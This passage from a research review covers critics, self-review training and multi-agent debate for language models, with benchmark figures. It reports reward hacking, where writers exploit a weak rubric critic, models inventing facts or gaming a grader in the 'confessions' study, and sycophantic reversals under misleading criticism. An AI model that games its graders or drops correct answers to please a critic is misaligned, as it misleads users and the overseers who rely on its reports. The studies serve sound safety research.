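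The detailed version solved 32 of these tasks and the general version solved 22, so Claude writing the solution probably accounts for much of the extra success. This is weak evidence that criticism helps, though the result may still be useful to a customer. Comparing the pair with Claude working alone at the same cost would show whether the weaker agent added anything. The same doubt applies to Microsoft's Critique feature, because its reviewer writes the improved report itself.

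Small critics did no better when trained on detailed critiques than on general ones. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on Claude's detailed critiques raised Qwen3-32B to 12.6%, and one trained on general critiques raised it to 13.8%. The difference is small but fits the explanation that a small model can learn to recognise a bad plan more easily than to write the right code.

### Models trained to check themselves

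A model can also be trained to review its own work. In 2024, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, which trains a model to answer a question, then answer again after being asked to look for mistakes. Ordinary rewards tend to teach a model to give its best answer first and then not change it. To avoid this, SCoRe's first stage keeps the first answer close to what the model would have written before this training and rewards a correct second answer. The second stage rewards each correct answer and adds a bonus for correcting a wrong first answer.

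On MATH, a second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy by about 11 points before training and raised it by about 4 points afterwards. The failure of self-review is not a fixed limit of language models, because training reversed it without a separate critic or outside information at answer time. The gain was modest, however, and the training needed questions with answers that a program could check.

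Mathematical proofs are harder to check, because a proof with a correct conclusion can still contain a faulty step. DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, first trains a critic on proofs graded by experts. A critic rewarded only for matching the grade could correctly give a proof a low mark but invent the faults, so another model checks whether the reported faults exist. The proof-writing model then earns rewards both for good proofs and for accurately assessing its own proofs, which gives it an incentive to find and fix faults before submitting.

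The system scored 118 of 120 points on the problems from the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. It wrote and checked many proofs for each problem, so the score does not measure what one round of self-review adds. The result still challenges the earlier pessimism more seriously than SCoRe does, because it concerns long arguments with no answer to look up.

OpenAI's work on "confessions", from December 2025, trains a model to disclose its faults rather than correct them. After answering, a version of GPT-5 writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The reward for this report depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting a fault. In tests that included invented facts and attempts to game a grader, the model often admitted what it had done, and training modestly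 improved the honesty of its reports.

A confession doesn't correct the wrong answer, so it doesn't contradict the finding that self-review rarely improves accuracy. It could still help a user decide what to check. It is least likely to help with errors that the model treats as fact, because the model then has nothing to report.

### Training a writer against an imperfect critic

A critic can also supply the rewards that train a writer, and the writer can then learn to exploit the critic's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions while a critic checked each answer against a list of criteria. Over time, the writers received credit for criteria that three stronger judges unanimously marked as unmet. This happened about seven times as often with the weaker of two critics,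 GPT-4o-mini, as with gpt-oss-120b. With the weaker critic, the reward kept rising after the stronger judges' scores had levelled off.

The better critic reduced the problem but did not remove it, and no critic can enforce a requirement that the list omits. Judges who did not use the list still preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with gpt-oss-120b. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise and less factually correct.

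## Debate between models, and answers that yield to wrong criticism

A single critic can mislead the writer, since nothing checks its objections. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question and review one another's answers, so the others may reject a wrong objection from one model. The method works only if the models give up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

### The protocol and its cost

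Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2023. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, followed the same steps:

1. Several agents, usually copies of one model, answer the question independently.
2. Each agent reads the answers that the others gave in the previous round, then keeps or revises its own.
3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A majority vote among the last answers decides the result.

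Du and colleagues reported that debate beat a single model on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. But three agents debating for two rounds write six answers, and a vote among six independent answers would also beat a single one. Giving both methods the same amount of compute shows what the exchange itself adds. Huang and colleagues did this in an early test with GPT-3.5, and a simple vote beat the debate.

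Researchers define "equal" compute in different ways when they compare debate with a vote among independent samples. Agents in a debate must reread each other's answers in every round, which independent sampling avoids. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, debate generated about as many tokens as the vote (1.06 times) but processed 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long.

### Small models

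Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open models, nearly all with 35 billion parameters or fewer, on 100 problems from each of four sets. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers per problem. The control was the most common of nine independent answers from the same model.

| Test | Single answer | Debate | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
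| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate and the vote each beat the single answer by 4 points on average. The only significant difference between them was on common-sense questions, where the vote was 2.3 points ahead. The comparison also favored debate, because it matched the number of answers but didn't count the extra text that models read in a debate.

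The debates did correct errors. Agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and did the reverse in 4.0%. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed level through the fifth.

On a fifth task, writing biographies of 40 computer scientists, the gap was larger. Among the claims that judges could verify, 54.6% were right in a single biography, 55.6% after debate and 64.6% in nine independent biographies. However, each of the nine is a single biography, so on average they should be about as accurate as one. The extra ten points probably come from how the researchers pooled the claims.

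In their first results, debate scored 1.8 points below the vote, mostly because of a technical fault. A debate transcript grows every round, and five models that reason at length ran out of room in their context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. They returned empty answers, which the program marked as wrong. After the researchers enlarged the window and repeated the affected runs, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. The effect of a token limit can therefore be mistaken for a failure of reasoning, and the next study may have the same problem.

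### A debate that scored below a single answer

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used GSM-Hard, a version of the school mathematics set with large, unusual numbers. Ten copies of a model answered each problem over three rounds and then voted. In the debate, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the control, called isolated self-correction, each copy saw only its own previous answer.

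| Model and test | Single answer | Debate | Isolated self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, hard MMLU questions | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hard MMLU questions | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard MMLU questions | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

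Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six rows, although neither of Llama's differences is significant. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The 48.3% comes from ten copies that each revise twice and then vote, so it does not contradict the earlier evidence against self-critique. Much of the gain over a single answer may come from the vote.

Ministral's result on GSM-Hard is the outlier. In the debate, its agents abandoned a right answer 70% of the time after reading the other agents' responses. On 53% of the problems, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer, but the vote chose it on only 20.7%. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that this extra text destabilised the model's reasoning.

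The limit on reply length may be another cause of the collapse. The program cut off every reply at 350 tokens. If the reported token counts cover the ten replies of the last round, as they appear to, Ministral's replies averaged 338 tokens in the debate and 253 in self-correction. The prompt asked for the reasoning before the answer, so many debate replies may have stopped before giving an answer. For the MMLU questions, the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens because the shorter one had produced many badly formatted replies, especially from Ministral. With the higher limit, Ministral's debate score was only 3.3 points below self-correction. The questions also differed, so this does not prove that the limit caused the collapse, but the 27.6-point gap is weak evidence about debate in general.

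Another, more informative control gave each copy reasoning about unrelated problems instead of the other agents' solutions. On 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, Qwen scored 63.2% with the irrelevant text and 58.8% in the debate, a significant difference.

### A larger model

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They also tested mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model write proposals, the next layer of copies reads them all and writes improved versions, and a final copy combines these into one answer. Each method could use up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer.

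| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | – | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | Ten answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | Four agents, two rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | Five copies, four layers | 71.4% |

Madaan and colleagues' self-refinement loop scored below the single answer while using more compute.

Debate beats self-consistency by 13 of the 1,000 questions and mixture-of-agents beats it by 27, but each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points. The researchers also chose the best of many configurations for each method on the same questions they used to compare the methods. This favours debate and mixture-of-agents, which each have two settings to adjust, over self-consistency, which has one. The researchers' case rests more on the pattern of results, since mixture-of-agents also led on a second test.

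Model size does not seem to explain the difference from the small-model studies. Wunderlich and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Pro tests with Llama 3.1 8B and report that multi-agent methods again made better use of compute than single-agent ones, although no method reached 53%. The questions may matter more, since MMLU-Pro left more room for improvement than some of the other tests. Extra compute added about 9 points on questions the model usually got wrong and 2 points on those it usually got right. Budgets also differed between the studies. Wunderlich and colleagues matched estimated running time, so the extra reading in a debate used little of the budget, because a model reads text much faster than it writes it. Matching total tokens, as someone paying per token might, would be less favourable to debate. But Ferreira and colleagues did not count the extra reading at all, so the counting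 method does not explain why debate did no better than a vote in their tests.

The best method varies even among models of similar size. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a single answer, a vote among three answers, and a debate between two agents with a moderator, each limited to 960 generated tokens per question. The paper tested Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B on school mathematics and on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

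| Model and test | Single answer | Vote among three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MuSiQue | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral, MuSiQue | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama, school mathematics | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral, school mathematics | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate won only in the first row, where the vote often stopped well short of the token limit and debate used several times as many tokens. Llama's debate score in mathematics may be poor because the debate split its 960 tokens among seven calls, leaving 192 for each agent's first solution.

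### Teams of different models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a team of different models might gain more from debate. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models, each from a different model family, and again compared three rounds of debate with a vote among nine answers, three from each model. The vote scored 89.4% and the debate 88.4%. The difference of 1.04 points is small but statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61), and a second sample of problems gave nearly the same result. Teams of four different models, with the strongest or weakest model appearing twice, did about as well by debating as by voting.

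Mixing models did help. In 19 combinations of team and test, teams of weaker models beat their own best member by at least 10 points. Mixed teams also overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies. But in those 19 cases, the vote beat the best member by 16.4 points and the debate beat it by 13.5, so most of the benefit came from pooling different models' answers. The strength of the members mattered more than their variety. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, and teams of three weak ones averaged 75.6%.

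Wunderlich and colleagues also found that adding weaker models can lower accuracy. A mixture-of-agents with three copies of the 70-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 67.5% when two copies of the 8-billion-parameter version were added. Using models from different companies also adds limited variety, because they often choose the same wrong answer.

An easier way to create variety is to give copies of one model different personas, such as a meticulous analyst. Ferreira and colleagues found that this lowered debate accuracy from 84.4% to 81.9% on average. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy more than three very different ones, so the drop came from adopting a persona at all.

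### Agreement without accuracy

Debate can also remove the warning a user gets when independent answers disagree. On the hard MMLU questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that an average of 90.1% of Qwen's ten agents gave the same answer after debating, compared with 81.7% after revising alone, but debate was less accurate. If the three chatbots that invented titles for Kalai's dissertation had debated and settled on one title, the user would not have seen the conflict that exposed the inventions.

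The agents converged partly by following the majority. Qwen's agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round in 85.5% of cases on the MMLU questions. On GSM-Hard, the rate was already 69.4% when each agent read two others, and it rose only to 73.4% when each read all nine. Following a majority is often sensible, and Qwen's agents changed 18.8% of their wrong answers on GSM-Hard to right ones while abandoning 6.9% of their right ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna still measured lower team accuracy than in self-correction, because voting cannot correct a wrong answer that the copies agree on.

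Hu and colleagues instead tested voting first and debating only when the answers disagree, using the 300 MuSiQue questions. For Llama, debating every question corrected 47 answers that the vote had got wrong, but changed 37 right answers to wrong ones. On the 74 questions where all three votes differed, debate corrected 16 answers and made only 2 right answers wrong. Debating only those questions gave an accuracy of 45.0%, compared with 43.7% for debating every question. Ministral's accuracy rose from 49.0% with voting alone to 50.7%. Neither gain is statistically significant.

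The rule misses most of the useful debates. Hu and colleagues state that in 66% of the cases where debate helped, the three votes had been unanimous and wrong. Their own table implies a lower figure for Llama, 17 of 47 cases, or 36%. The 66% matches the table only if it includes the 14 cases in which two of the three votes had agreed. Either way, in most of the cases that debate corrected, at least two samples had made the same error, so disagreement gave little or no warning.

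Larger recent models may be less likely to follow one another. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 political and social questions that have no right answer. The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies when instructed to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when instructed to be hostile. Yet in every group, models' final choices matched their initial ones in more than 92% of comparisons. The wording of a debate is therefore poor evidence of whether a model changed its position. The study does not measure accuracy, and models may hold an opinion more firmly than an answer to a mathematics problem.

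### Safety and oversight

Debate may be better suited to judging whether an answer is harmful. In *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), models answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content, read one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds. A separate evaluator labelled each answer safe or unsafe, because a group that shares a flawed belief may be unable to correct itself. On HarmBench, a public set of such prompts, debate alone reduced unsafe answers by up to 17.7%. The reduction exceeded 23.5% when the system also stored lessons from earlier failures.

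This fits Huang and colleagues' view that models are better at noticing inappropriate text than at finding errors in reasoning. A model can also make an answer safer by leaving something out, which requires no new knowledge. The reduction in unsafe answers does not by itself show that debate beats self-critique with the same number of tokens. Counting unsafe answers also cannot show whether the revised answers became less useful.

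Debate is also meant to help a judge choose between answers that the judge could not have produced alone. Qian cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate helped the judge when the debaters could read a source article that the judge could not, but results on other tasks were mixed. In the article task, the benefit came from information the judge did not have, much as critics benefited from access to search results or databases.

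### One round of misleading criticism

In a debate or review, the writer may receive criticism that is wrong but well argued. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, uses "false reversal" for cases where mistaken criticism leads an agent to break correct work. In this report's terms, the critic makes a false rejection and the writer then damages its answer.

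In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (June 2025), Ming, Ke and colleagues measured how easily models' answers yield to wrong criticism. They tested five models on four sets of questions: ARC-Challenge (school science), GPQA Diamond (graduate science), WinoGrande (deciding which of two options completes a sentence) and SimpleQA. Each model answered a question, read one piece of criticism and could then revise its answer. The prompt told it to assess the criticism carefully and to change its answer only if the change was justified.

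Criticism lowered accuracy even when it included no argument. After a stock reply saying that the answer looked wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 96.5% to 76.0%, and that of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from about 98% to 93%.

A second kind of critic was a language model instructed to mislead. One version invented studies, statistics and authorities in a scholarly tone. The other used a conversational tone and leading questions to create doubt. In the paper's example, the model answers that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, and the critic claims that recent scholarship points to Christopher Marlowe.

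In one condition, the critic spoke only when the answer was right. Every loss of accuracy in that condition is therefore a false reversal, and dividing the loss by the original accuracy gives the share of right answers that the model abandoned:

| Model and type of criticism | ARC-Challenge | GPQA Diamond | WinoGrande | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, invented evidence | 45% | 58% | 63% | 36% |
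| GPT-4o, leading questions | 36% | 60% | 54% | 45% |
| o4-mini, invented evidence | 3% | 15% | 7% | 20% |
| o4-mini, leading questions | 7% | 21% | 21% | 39% |

Another reasoning model, o3-mini, behaved much like o4-mini, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 32B, which do not reason at length before answering, were closer to GPT-4o. The reasoning models were much harder to mislead, but they still gave up many right answers on the harder sets. Ming and colleagues report no consistent difference between leading questions and invented evidence, but leading questions did more damage to both reasoning models on all four sets.

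The earlier formula for a critic's net effect explains why a critic that always objects is so harmful to a strong writer. Such a critic has a recall of 100% and a false-rejection rate of 100%, so only the repair and damage rates matter. GPT-4o was right on 96.5% of ARC-Challenge questions. When the critic objected to every answer with invented evidence, it repaired 58.3% of its wrong answers and damaged about 45.5% of its right ones:

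0.035 × 0.583 − 0.965 × 0.455 = −0.419

This matches the measured fall of 41.9 points, to 54.6%. The high repair rate comes from very few wrong answers. On SimpleQA, where most answers were wrong, GPT-4o repaired only 3.6% of the wrong ones after the same kind of criticism, because an invented study doesn't supply the missing fact.

Over four rounds of objections, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 often switched from a right answer to a wrong one and back again, while o4-mini rarely did. Qwen2.5's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when Qwen2.5 itself wrote the misleading criticism, and to 60.4% when GPT-4.1, a stronger model, wrote it.

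Real quotations from the web were the most damaging. For a new test set, WAFER-QA, a web-searching agent collected passages supporting an answer other than the official one. Most of the models lost more than half their accuracy, with o4-mini the main exception. Some of these reversals are defensible. For a question about which product can use petroleum as a raw material, the official answer is plastic soda bottles. The critic argued for aluminium cans, citing evidence that aluminium smelters use a material made from crude oil. A better reply would have pointed out the ambiguity, but even when the prompt allowed this, no model did so in more than 27% of cases.

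### Recording the evidence before the criticism

One remedy is to tell the model to stand firm, but it may then ignore valid criticism too. Bui, at Google, tried changing the order of events instead. People who know how a decision turned out tend to misremember how strong the evidence looked beforehand, and the former poker player Annie Duke advises writing it down first. In Bui's method, an agent makes a private list, the Claim Checklist, before it sees the user's reply. Each entry contains:

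- a claim that someone could check;
- the evidence for it, such as a passed test, or a note that there is none;
- the agent's confidence in it, from 0 to 1.

The list also records approaches that the agent has already ruled out. When the reply arrives, the program adds the checklist and a set of rules to the prompt. The agent identifies which claims the reply concerns, then acts according to its recorded confidence and how specific the reply is:

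| Confidence in the claim | Vague reply | Specific reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | Keep the work and ask what failed | Check the reported fault and revise only if the check confirms it |
| Below 0.5 | Ask a question first if several claims could be at fault | Fix that claim and leave the rest alone |

Suppose an agent has written a sales report. In its checklist, the agent recorded that sales grew by 12% (confidence 0.95, recalculated from the table) and that the figures exclude a division sold in March (confidence 0.4, not checked). If the user writes that growth was 14%, the agent recalculates it. If the user writes that the division is still in the figures, the agent corrects that part without changing the growth rate.

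Bui tested the method on 20 finished reports and calculations with each of five Gemini models, for 100 trials. In 75 trials the user wrongly criticized a correct draft, and in the other 25 the user correctly pointed out a fault.

| Method | Right drafts broken | Faulty drafts fixed | Drafts right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 41 of 75 (54.7%) | 24 of 25 (96%) | 58% |
| Checklist written after the complaint | 34 of 75 (45.3%) | 24 of 25 (96%) | 65% |
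| Checklist without confidence figures | 32 of 75 (42.7%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 66% |
| Full checklist written before the complaint | 9 of 75 (12.0%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 89% |

The second row isolates the effect of timing, since the checklist and rules stayed the same and only the order changed. Writing the list after the complaint gave less than a quarter of the improvement. Bui attributes this to the model writing a weaker record that agrees with the complaint. The third row is harder to interpret because that version also had different rules for revising, so it does not show how much the confidence figures contributed. This matters because models' stated confidence is often too high.

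The checklist led the model to reject one valid report in 25, too small a sample to measure this effect precisely. A larger test used 476 difficult academic questions. Half of the user's hints wrongly challenged a right answer and half pointed out a real error. The score averaged the share of mistaken hints that the model resisted and the share of valid hints that it accepted. The checklist raised this score by 6 to 7 points for each of four models. Increasingly forceful instructions to stand firm only reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

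In the report test, the checklist mainly helped the older and smaller models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made 14 of 15 correct drafts wrong without the checklist and 1 with it. Gemini 4.0 Argon, the newest model, made none wrong without it and 1 with it, and its final accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. In another test on academic questions, Argon's final accuracy fell from 68.1% to 63.8% with the checklist. The strongest models may therefore gain little from the checklist, at least against simple complaints.

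False reversals were still common in other tasks. When the models judged whether a program met its requirements, a complaint without any example of a failure led them to withdraw 12.2% of their correct approvals. The complaint lowered their confidence by about the same amount whether or not the requirement was met, so it gave them no information about which approvals were wrong. With the checklist, they withdrew 1 approval in 6,130.

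Writing a checklist too early can also make an agent stick to a mistake. In long programming sessions, smaller models sometimes committed to unfinished code they had not yet tested. In Bui's alternative, the agent first gives one overall confidence figure and writes a full checklist only if that figure is below 0.9. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, this raised the share of real bugs fixed after a valid report from 52% to 74% and used 85% fewer tokens for checklists than writing one every turn. Judging by the paper's combined scores, the false-reversal rate was 5% to 7% with or without the checklist.

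Bui tested only Gemini models, and simulated users wrote the complaints, usually as short objections with no evidence. These are milder than the invented studies and web quotations in Ming and colleagues' work, against which the rules offer less protection. The agent has to check any specific criticism, even if it is false, and a model without a search tool or a program to run can only check it against its own memory. In long coding sessions, the agent also sometimes copied a user's mistaken complaint into a later checklist as if it were a verified fact.
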